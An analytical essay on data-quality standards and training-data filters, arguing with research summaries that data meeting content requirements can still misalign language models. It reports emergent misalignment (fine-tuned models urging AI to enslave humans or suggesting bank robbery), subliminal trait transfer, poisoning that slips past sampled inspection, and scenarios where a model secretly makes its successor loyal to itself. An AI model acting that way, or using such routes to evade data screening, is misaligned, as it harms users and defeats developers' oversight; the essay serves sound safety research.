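The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, defines quality as the degree to which an object's "inherent characteristics" meet requirements. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Quality*. NATO's glossary entry *quality* takes the same wording from ISO 8000-2, a 2022 vocabulary for data quality. In May 2026 ISO replaced the 2015 edition with *Quality management — Fundamentals and vocabulary* (2026), which adds terms and modifies some definitions.

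This sounds like Crosby, but ISO treats quality as a matter of degree, from poor to excellent, while Crosby wanted a yes or a no. ISO also uses "requirement" much more broadly than a writer of specifications would. ERA's *Requirement* defines it as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and only the stated ones count as specified. If people customarily expect a customer-service assistant not to lie, honesty is a requirement in ISO's sense even if the company never wrote it down. A note to the 2015 definition, also in ERA's glossary, adds that to satisfy a customer, a company may have to meet an expectation that is neither stated, implied nor obligatory.

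Earlier ISO definitions of quality were closer to Juran's. *Quality*, a page by the consultancy Transition Support, quotes the 1986 definition as the totality of characteristics that bear on a product's ability to satisfy "stated or implied needs". ISO changed "needs" to "requirements" in 2000. This moved the wording from fitness to conformance, but much of the old meaning survived because a requirement is itself a need or expectation. Transition Support complains that the earlier wording did not specify whose needs counted.

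ISO partly answers this in the explanatory text of the 2015 edition, which makes quality depend on how well products and services satisfy customers and also on their effects, whether intended or not, on "relevant interested parties". This resembles Taguchi's loss to society but is narrower, because the relevant parties are those who pose a significant risk to the organisation's sustainability if it does not meet their needs. That is too narrow for a safety evaluation, since it might exclude a stranger whom a fraudster cheats with the model's help.

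The word "inherent" in ISO's definition of quality is also awkward for data. ISO contrasts inherent characteristics, which exist in the object, with assigned ones. A document's wording is inherent, but its licence looks assigned, since the owner can withdraw it without changing the text. The definition therefore suits content requirements better than provenance requirements.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

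ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have written a separate series of standards on data for machine learning. Part 1, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines the terms. Data have quality if they meet "the organization's data requirements for a specified context", which is conformance. But a quality requirement is defined as a requirement for properties that satisfy "needs which ensue from the purpose" of using the data, which is fitness for use. An organisation that follows both definitions derives requirements from its purpose for the data and then checks the data against them, which are the two tasks that Shewhart gave the engineer in 1931.

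The definitions don't make clear what to call data that meet requirements that serve the purpose badly, such as the clean question-and-answer pairs that taught a company's assistant to flatter. The pairs were good by the definition of data quality, but one could argue that the company had never written proper quality requirements. The organisation writes the requirements, and neither definition requires anyone else to check that they follow from the purpose.

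ISO/IEC also define provenance as information on the origin or generation of a dataset, its authenticity or its ownership. By this definition, a dataset whose records are missing has no provenance, even though it has an origin. This makes provenance easier to audit, but it blurs the difference between how people made a dataset and what is recorded about it.

Four further parts build on this vocabulary:

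- Part 2 contains a model of data quality, measures for it and guidance on reporting the results.
- Part 3 sets requirements for the process by which an organisation manages data quality, without prescribing detailed methods or measurements.
- Part 4 describes common approaches to preparing training and evaluation data, including how to organise labelling, and covers reinforcement learning as well as learning from labelled examples.
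- Part 5, which BSI, the British standards body, describes in its catalogue, gives an organisation's governing body a framework for overseeing all of this.

The European edition of part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists 23 characteristics of data quality. Besides familiar ones such as accuracy and completeness, it includes balance, diversity and representativeness, which matter more for training a model than for running a payroll. In the final draft of part 2, ISO/IEC define a measurement function as a calculation that combines one or more measured quantities. For three of the characteristics, a hospital with 10,000 discharge letters could use very simple calculations:

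- Completeness is the share of fields that are not empty. With 12 fields per letter and 600 empty fields, it is 1 − 600/120,000, or 0.995.
- Balance is the number of letters from the smallest department divided by the number from the largest. With 200 from paediatrics and 4,000 from cardiology, it is 0.05.
- Representativeness compares a group's share of the letters with its share of the target population, meaning the population about which the project will draw inferences. If patients over 85 account for 2 percent of the letters and 10 percent of the hospital's patients, it is 0.2.

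The hospital has to choose a passing threshold for each of these measures. A completeness of 0.995 passes if the threshold is 0.99 and fails if it is 0.999. Measuring representativeness also requires knowing the target population, which a hospital knows but the developer of a general-purpose model usually does not.

Companies can obtain a certificate for part 3 from SGS, an inspection and certification firm. The certificate covers how a company manages data quality, so a company could deserve it and still produce a dataset that it had specified badly. The series is voluntary, unlike the data requirements in the EU AI Act.

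### Filters as specifications

Every web filter contains a requirement, and the text that passes the filter conforms to it. The filter is in effect a specification, though few developers of language models would describe it as one.

Two widely copied sets of rules come from C4 and DeepMind's language model Gopher. C4 includes only lines that end in a punctuation mark and excludes every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose. The Gopher team kept pages of 50 to 100,000 words with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. These rules take very little computation to check, and they remove a lot of menus and garbled text. However, they also pass a well-punctuated page of fraudulent investment advice. The curly-bracket rule also rejects working JavaScript that would help a coding assistant.

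Quality classifiers use examples instead of written rules. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the developer picks a reference set that counts as good, trains the classifier to tell its documents from ordinary web pages, and keeps the top-scoring fraction. Meta used Wikipedia as the reference set for its LLaMA model. Nait Saada and colleagues used six sets, ranging from about 2,250 school science questions to 6.3 million mathematical documents. The developer defines "quality" by choosing the reference set, and that choice can be hard to see in a finished corpus.

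It is tempting to read such a filter as "keep the pages that resemble Wikipedia", but the score measures something else. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, and trains on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, the score of a document x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of meeting x in the reference set and on the web. Suppose one type of page makes up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web, and another makes up 20 percent of the reference set and 10 percent of the web. The rare type scores 0.91 and the common type 0.67, although the common type is far more typical of the reference set. What earns a high score is being unlike the rest of the web.

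Nait Saada and colleagues tested the effect by training models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of data. Scores on a science test generally rose. But for most reference sets, the models' predictions of the reference text improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference text less well than models trained on unfiltered data. The filters improved the data's fitness for the test, but not in the way their users assume.

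Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the classifier's score is a true measure of quality. On a true scale of quality, they argue, a model trained on clean data should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty data does, because clean data are easier to learn from. This held when they mixed clean documents with deliberately corrupted ones, but not when they selected documents by classifier score. They conclude that the score captures something closer to similarity of style or subject. Their criterion is debatable, because a developer who only wants good answers to science questions doesn't need data that meet it.

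Classifiers make mistakes too. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, trained a quality classifier on 500,000 labelled documents. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 75 percent. Running it over 6.5 billion documents took about 2,800 GPU hours, well under half of what a single training run takes at the largest DataComp-LM scale, so checking a whole corpus is practical. But the classifier read at most the first 512 tokens of each document, so the rest of any longer document went unchecked.

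How much a classifier's errors matter depends on how the requirement is worded. If a specification requires a score of at least 0.5 from a named classifier, any document with that score conforms by definition, even if it is badly written. If the specification requires well-written text, the classifier's score is only a measurement of conformance, with considerable error. The first wording makes disputes between buyer and supplier easy to settle, but it doesn't require the good writing that the buyer wanted.

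### Two filters that both select high quality

In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) wanted to select good French web pages without any examples of good French. They represented documents in a way that puts similar texts in different languages close together, trained a simple classifier on English examples and applied it to French pages.

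Seto and colleagues selected training text for French models using two sets of English examples that other researchers had used to define high quality. One was DataComp-LM's set of instructions and forum posts. The other came from FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the FineWeb corpus, and consisted of web pages that a language model had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. Seto and colleagues counted pages rated 2 or above as high quality. They then trained French models with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. The DataComp-LM examples led to a better model than unfiltered text did, but the FineWeb-Edu examples led to one that only matched the unfiltered baseline.

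Seto and colleagues suggest that a cut-off of 2 may have been too lenient, or that a simple classifier may not recognise textbook quality. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that FineWeb-Edu's idea of quality is sound but was poorly translated into a checkable rule. A buyer who read only "filtered for high quality" on the label could not have told the two corpora apart.

Messmer and colleagues filtered the French part of a corpus called FineWeb2 with a classifier whose examples included exam questions. Seto and colleagues used their own classifier to keep the top 10 percent of the same French data, about the same share as Messmer's filter kept. On six French tests of science and common sense, the average score was 51.6 without the extra filtering, 52.9 with Messmer's filter and 54.2 with Seto's. When the models also trained on English, the gap between the two filters shrank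 from 1.3 points to 0.6. Magnusson and colleagues found that repeated runs of a billion-parameter model can differ by about two points, so it is uncertain which filter is better. The French tests were also translated from English, which may favour a classifier trained on English examples.

"The top 10 percent" corresponds to a different minimum score in each corpus. For French pages in RedPajama2, a lightly filtered web corpus, a page needed a score of about 0.22 to reach the top tenth. In FineWeb2, which had already gone through other filters, it needed 0.29. A French page with a score of 0.25 would conform in RedPajama2 but not in FineWeb2. A fixed minimum score avoids this, but the developer then cannot know in advance how much text will be left.

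The same study shows how much ISO/IEC's "specified context" matters. Seto and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu as the high-quality corpus in their experiments with French and German, but as the low-quality one in an experiment with Chinese exam questions, because a corpus of Chinese educational pages covered the exam subjects better.

### What a clean sample proves

When no reliable classifier exists for a requirement, people have to read documents, and they can read only a sample. If a share p of the documents in a corpus violates the requirement, a random sample of n documents has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of containing no violations. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At higher violation rates, a clean sample would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so an inspector who finds no violations in n documents can say with 95 percent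 confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n.

If an inspector finds no violations in a sample of 3,000 documents, the bound on the violation rate is 0.1 percent. That may be adequate for spelling mistakes, but in a corpus of 260 million documents it still allows 260,000 violations. The bound also assumes that the sample is random and that the inspector recognises every violation. If the inspector misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, where n is the number of documents sampled.

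Some harms need far fewer documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to compromise models of several sizes. Suppose that 250 such documents are hidden among 260 million, and that an inspector reads a random million. Each harmful document has a 259/260 chance of staying out of the sample, so the probability of missing all of them is about

(259/260)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.38

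An inspector who reads a million documents still has a better than one-in-three chance of finding none of the 250 harmful ones. By the 3/n rule, that clean sample would be consistent with up to about 780 harmful documents in the corpus. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 250, the inspector would have to read about 3.1 million documents and could expect to find three, which is enough to reject the corpus but leaves the other harmful documents unidentified.

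Running a classifier over the whole corpus does better if the harmful documents share a feature it can detect. Suppose it catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It then flags about 237 harmful documents and 2.6 million harmless ones, or about 11,000 false alarms for every real case. That is too many to read, but the developer can delete everything flagged, losing about 1 percent of the corpus. About a dozen harmful documents remain, and a new random sample of a million documents would miss all of them about 95 percent of the time.

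## Data that meet a specification and still make a model harmful

An inspector who read every record in a dataset, and made no mistakes, could still pass data that misalign a model. The specification may simply have left something out, in which case a longer list would help. A more pessimistic argument holds that content requirements fall short however many there are:

1. A content requirement judges what the records say.
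2. What a model learns also depends on the context of the records, on their source and on the other data.
3. So no list of content requirements guarantees a safe model.

The conclusion is false if taken literally, because a list that rejects every dataset never accepts a harmful one. A claim worth testing would cover only lists that people can write before training and that still accept useful data. Such a list fails if it gives the same result for two datasets when only one of them makes a model harmful. The error is a false pass if the list accepts both and a false rejection if it rejects both.

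### Insecure code, requested and unrequested

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to behave badly at one narrow task can make it behave badly at unrelated tasks, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) summarises the version published in Nature in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. For example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

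In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans describes the data and controls from a project he worked on with Betley. In each example, a novice asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that it does not mention. When the team replaced the insecure code with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. When they kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as education, they got "basically no misalignment".

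A rule that applies only to the code cannot distinguish the harmful dataset from the one with rewritten requests. Both meet a requirement that the code run and contain no personal data, and both fail a requirement that it have no known vulnerabilities, even though the second dataset did no harm. But the request is also part of the record, so an inspector could require that no answer contain a vulnerability the user did not ask for. That is still a content requirement, and it separates the two datasets correctly. The control is therefore evidence against requirements that apply to answers in isolation, such as passing a security scan, but not against content requirements in general.

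Evans tentatively explains why it matters whether the user asked for the flawed code. A well-meaning assistant is unlikely to give a novice flawed code without a warning, and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious. The data contain no examples of good behaviour to counteract this. If the user has asked for flawed code, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so training on these examples need not change the model's character.

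In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) left the insecure code in the training answers unchanged and added one sentence before each conversation: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without that sentence, the fine-tuned model was misaligned far less often than a model trained on the unmodified data. A longer instruction saying that the code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded one with no mention of errors did not. Tan and colleagues think the added sentence makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. An inspector searching for signs of malice would reject the data with the added sentence, although it produced the safer model.

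The figure of 20 percent depends on how the researchers measured it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies reuse a small set of questions, and that the rate changes with the questions, the grading model and the thresholds. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in what they did wrong. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The contrast with these controls was more reliable than the overall rate, as the controls showed almost no increase in misalignment.

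### Wrong advice and odd tastes

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) repeated the experiment in eight domains outside programming: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each domain, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers in any domain became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad advice about cars proposed robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers did not become misaligned.

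A requirement that every answer be correct would have sorted all of the advice datasets properly, but checking it would be expensive because subtle errors would need an expert to catch. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail. The subtle errors also produced slightly more misalignment. Part of that gap may come from the grading, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

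Requiring correct answers does not help when an answer cannot be wrong. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unusual preferences. In one example, the assistant is asked what music it likes and answers that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular preferences did not. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, reports from further comparisons that the unpopularity of the preferences caused the misalignment.

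Each of these harmful datasets closely resembles another that did little or no harm, and someone could write a rule to tell the two apart.

| Data that misaligned the model | Similar data that did so little or not at all | A rule that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody asked for | Insecure code that the user requested for a stated reason | No vulnerability without a request for one |
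| Insecure code with no instruction | The same code after a sentence calling the assistant evil | Insecure code must follow such a sentence |
| Wrong advice about car maintenance | Correct advice about car maintenance | Every answer is correct |
| Unpopular tastes in music and art | Popular tastes in music and art | No unpopular tastes |

The rules in the second and fourth rows would look absurd to anyone who had not seen the experiments. A specification can cover only the dangers its writers foresee. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Writers can now add requirements against the known cases, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

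Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is more predictable than its reputation suggests. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question lay from the average representation of the training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This distance helps predict where misalignment will appear, but by itself it is not enough to identify which datasets to reject, because the researchers already knew that all their datasets were harmful, and harmless data have nearby questions too.

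The same researchers found that the format of training data can affect misalignment even when the content stays the same. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as computer functions, and insecure code as conversational advice. Misalignment fell in every case, by an average of 52.5 percent. A requirement that covered only whether the advice was sound would not have distinguished between the two formats.

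Other screens judge data by a model's internal activity. *Knowingly Wrong (2026)* describes a proposal to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning by measuring how strongly they point along "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as malice. A specification could include this check because it does not require knowing how the finished model behaves. But the result depends on both the text and the model that processes it, so the specification would have to name the model.

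### Traits that pass through numbers

A reader who knows what to look for can usually see something odd in the records that cause emergent misalignment. Much less is visible in the records that cause subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in Nature in April 2026. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on data written by a teacher model acquires a trait of the teacher's that the data do not mention.

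Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree and generate data consisting only of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers named the teacher's favourite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

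In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the objection that some hint slipped through the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell better than chance which ones went with which trait. His answer shows that a model used as an inspector would miss the signal, but the signal could still be in the text.

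A simplified calculation shows how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that giving the teacher its trait changes them by a small amount d. On some input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how the output on x responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss and learning rate η, its parameters change by

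Δ = η JᵀJd

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product of Δ and d:

d · Δ = η‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. On any input, whether a list of numbers or a recipe, the step moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. The calculation assumes small changes and a student trained on the teacher's full output, and it does not predict how much of the trait the student will acquire.

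It also assumes that teacher and student share a starting point, which helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on numbers generated by one another. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in the control group. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent did, and their preference typically rose by less than one percentage point. Transfer also occurred between models with different architectures. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that had damaged the students' general language ability.

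### Faithful paraphrases

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026), Gisler, He and Qiu tested a more natural kind of training text than numbers. They prompted a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from one that had not been prompted to love an animal.

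Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins as their favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls.

Gisler and colleagues also had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and for eagles by 12.8. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant increase, so mentions of dolphins alone do not explain the result. The students picked up the preference even though the data met a very strict content requirement, that paraphrases keep the right meaning even when it is hostile to the trait.

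The study has clear limits. The researchers did not have people systematically rate the paraphrases for faithfulness. A second model rejected only about 2 percent of the paraphrases the first had accepted, and when the researchers read the rejected paraphrases of insults, they found nine that softened or reversed the meaning. The trait tested was a preference for particular animals, and the untrained model already named dolphins about a third of the time. It is unknown whether misalignment also spreads through paraphrases. *Beyond Owls (2026)* shows at least that subliminal learning can transmit skills as well as preferences, because student models became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher model's filtered answers to ordinary instructions.

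These experiments also show why the second premise should say that a model learns from features of the text that an inspector can't interpret, rather than from the source of its data. A training program receives only the text. If a neutral teacher happened to write exactly the same numbers as an owl-loving one, the student would learn the same thing from them. The source matters because it leaves patterns in the text that readers do not recognise.

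Some of these patterns are fairly simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial sequences produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36 percent in another. An inspector could check such frequencies, but would need numbers from the same model without the trait to tell which are abnormal, and so would have to know which model wrote the data.

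*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning? (2026)* concludes that data attribution can't reliably find the signal. Attribution methods usually found the most influential tokens, but sometimes the tokens they ranked as least influential transferred as much of the trait as a random selection did.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026 Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, challenged the importance of the effect. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and popular way to fine-tune. Instead of changing a large matrix of parameters W₀ directly, it freezes W₀ and adds a correction, the product of two much smaller matrices:

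W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α scales its size. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned open models on 10,000 examples at many ranks. The transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and weak again at high ranks. The transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters directly.

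Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the instructions given to the student. They trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under the same instruction, but in 0.9 percent under an instruction that called it Qwen, its real name. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile channel. They could not examine GPT-4.1, where the effect is strong and consistent, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

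In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November that Nief and colleagues had found the strongest transfer at the middle ranks because they used the same learning rate at every rank. The lowest ranks need a much higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning still transferred almost none of the preference from 25,800 examples but transferred it strongly from 500,000. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new examples. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning, in a 160-million-parameter model.

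The claim that subliminal learning is only a product of LoRA has therefore not held up, but Feng and colleagues confirmed Nief and colleagues' broader point that its strength depends heavily on how the student is trained. After training on the same 25,800 examples from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student.

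This comparison supports the argument against content requirements better than any of the experiments with two datasets, because the text of two datasets always differs in some way that a better rule might detect. Here the text was identical, so any content requirement would either accept the data for both students or reject them for both, and would be wrong for one. A love of cats is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can be transmitted in the same way. If its transmission also depends on the training method, a list of requirements that rejects such data to protect one buyer will deny them to another who could use them safely.

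### The rest of the mixture

The other data in a training mixture can weaken or strengthen the effect of a harmful dataset. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers and found that whether a model became broadly misaligned depended on the share that were incorrect. They also fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment on their tests, although it may persist under cues that the tests did not include.

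Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect. A developer therefore can't assume that the clean data in a large mixture will dilute a few bad records enough to make them tolerable. An inspector who checks each dataset on its own can't detect such interactions. Checking the finished mixture would help only if the inspector knew which combinations were dangerous.

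### What provenance requirements can add

A defender of specifications can reply that content requirements were meant to be used alongside other requirements. If dangerous patterns come from dangerous sources, a buyer can require the supplier to say where every record came from, and refuse data from any model that has not passed a safety test. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest that tracking provenance and testing the teacher model directly may still work where inspecting the text fails.

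The reply works for the simplest cases. A teacher told to love owls, or one that gives openly malicious answers, would fail a test or show up in the logs. Testing the teacher also fits the idea of a specification, because the supplier can do it before anyone trains the student. Provenance records might even have helped a buyer spot the problem with the original insecure code. According to Wang and colleagues, Betley's team adapted their examples from a dataset by Hubinger and colleagues, who had studied models with hidden triggers. A buyer who learned that a coding dataset came from such research would probably look into it further.

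A weaker rule would allow model-written data as long as the teacher and student were different models. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)*, the trait passes from teacher to student as a direction in the model's internal activity, and different models represent the same concept differently, which is a reason to expect the rule to work. Tang and colleagues' results show that the rule reduces the risk but does not remove it.

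Testing the teacher is also insufficient because two teachers with the same test score can pass on different amounts of a trait. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that expressed it. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about equally biased, but their students acquired much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but weakened its transfer to the students. Tang and colleagues conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data too. If another model wrote some of those data, the buyer has to ask about that model as well, and eventually there will be no records left to check.

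Much of the text scraped from the web has no reliably identified author, and a growing share comes from unidentified models. A provenance requirement is practical for a fine-tuning set that a supplier made to order, but in pretraining it would either exclude most of the corpus or rely on guesses about where the text came from.

An innocent origin does not make data safe either. A properly licensed survey of real people, with two annotators for every answer, could produce unpopular opinions about music that meet every provenance requirement a buyer is likely to write. It is uncertain whether those opinions would misalign a model, since most of the known cases use synthetic data. Wang and colleagues found that natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. That is some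 evidence in favour of human sources, but it also means the outcome depends on the buyer's model, which the supplier's records do not describe.

The students that trained on the same numbers from the cat-loving teacher also had data with the same provenance. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors of synthetic data consider how the buyer will use the data. A supplier could follow this advice by certifying a dataset for a named model and training method, but would first need evidence of how training on the dataset with that method affects that model.

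## When excluding harmful content helps and when it does not

Developers commonly remove harmful text before pretraining, reasoning that a model cannot learn what is not in its training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data, with more targeted filters to follow. To test whether such filters make false rejections, developers must also train on the discarded text, and several teams have now done this for different kinds of harmful content.

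### Toxic posts that led to a less toxic model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of filtered web text from the C4 corpus and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models on each mixture. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

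Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups. An automatic rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares the models trained on data with no 4chan posts and with 10 percent 4chan posts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, without changing its parameters.

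| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment, the model trained on them was less toxic than the one trained without them. The gap after DPO was larger on a second set of prompts, where the model trained on the posts scored 13.0 and the other 29.7. Excluding toxic posts is therefore right for a developer who releases the pretrained model as it stands, but wrong for one who goes on to preference training.

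Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how cleanly the model represents toxicity. The directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts partly overlap, because the model has more concepts than dimensions. They define the entanglement of a concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. Suppose that steering moves the activity by 10 units away from toxicity. A concept whose overlap with toxicity is 0.8 then shifts by 8 units, and one whose overlap is 0.3 shifts by 3. The less entangled toxicity is, the harder a developer can push against it without disturbing unrelated abilities.

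In a toy model with twelve features and only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In Olmo-1B, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a unit that combines information from different words. Adding 25 percent 4chan posts to the model's training data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it also produced more heads whose probes were especially accurate. These heads matter more than the small average gain because steering acts on the 30 best heads.

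But a cleaner representation can't be the whole explanation, because the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts rose to 25 percent, while toxicity after steering was lowest at 10 percent and then increased.

The practical gains are uneven too, with supervised fine-tuning benefiting by less than two points. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but raised its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, which means its typical probability for the correct next token fell by nearly half. Weak steering offered a much better trade-off, reducing toxicity to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65. The C4 model did worse on both measures even after strong steering, with toxicity of 19.8 and a loss of 2.88. These results come from small models, one kind of harm and an automatic rater, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of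 toxic text by experiment.

### Stories about misaligned AI

A corpus also contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction with murderous computers and research papers on deceptive models. A model acting as an AI assistant might imitate the AI described in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI.

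The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For 2,671 of these, the researchers had other models write training documents in which an AI faces a similar situation. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they show whether any effect carries over to new situations.

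A blocklist of terms about AI flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents. Removing those documents reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45 percent to 31 percent. Keeping them and adding roughly 1 percent more documents, which described well-behaved AI, reduced the rate to 9 percent. On the scenarios without matching documents, the rates were 40 percent for unfiltered text, 22 percent after filtering and 6 percent with the added documents.

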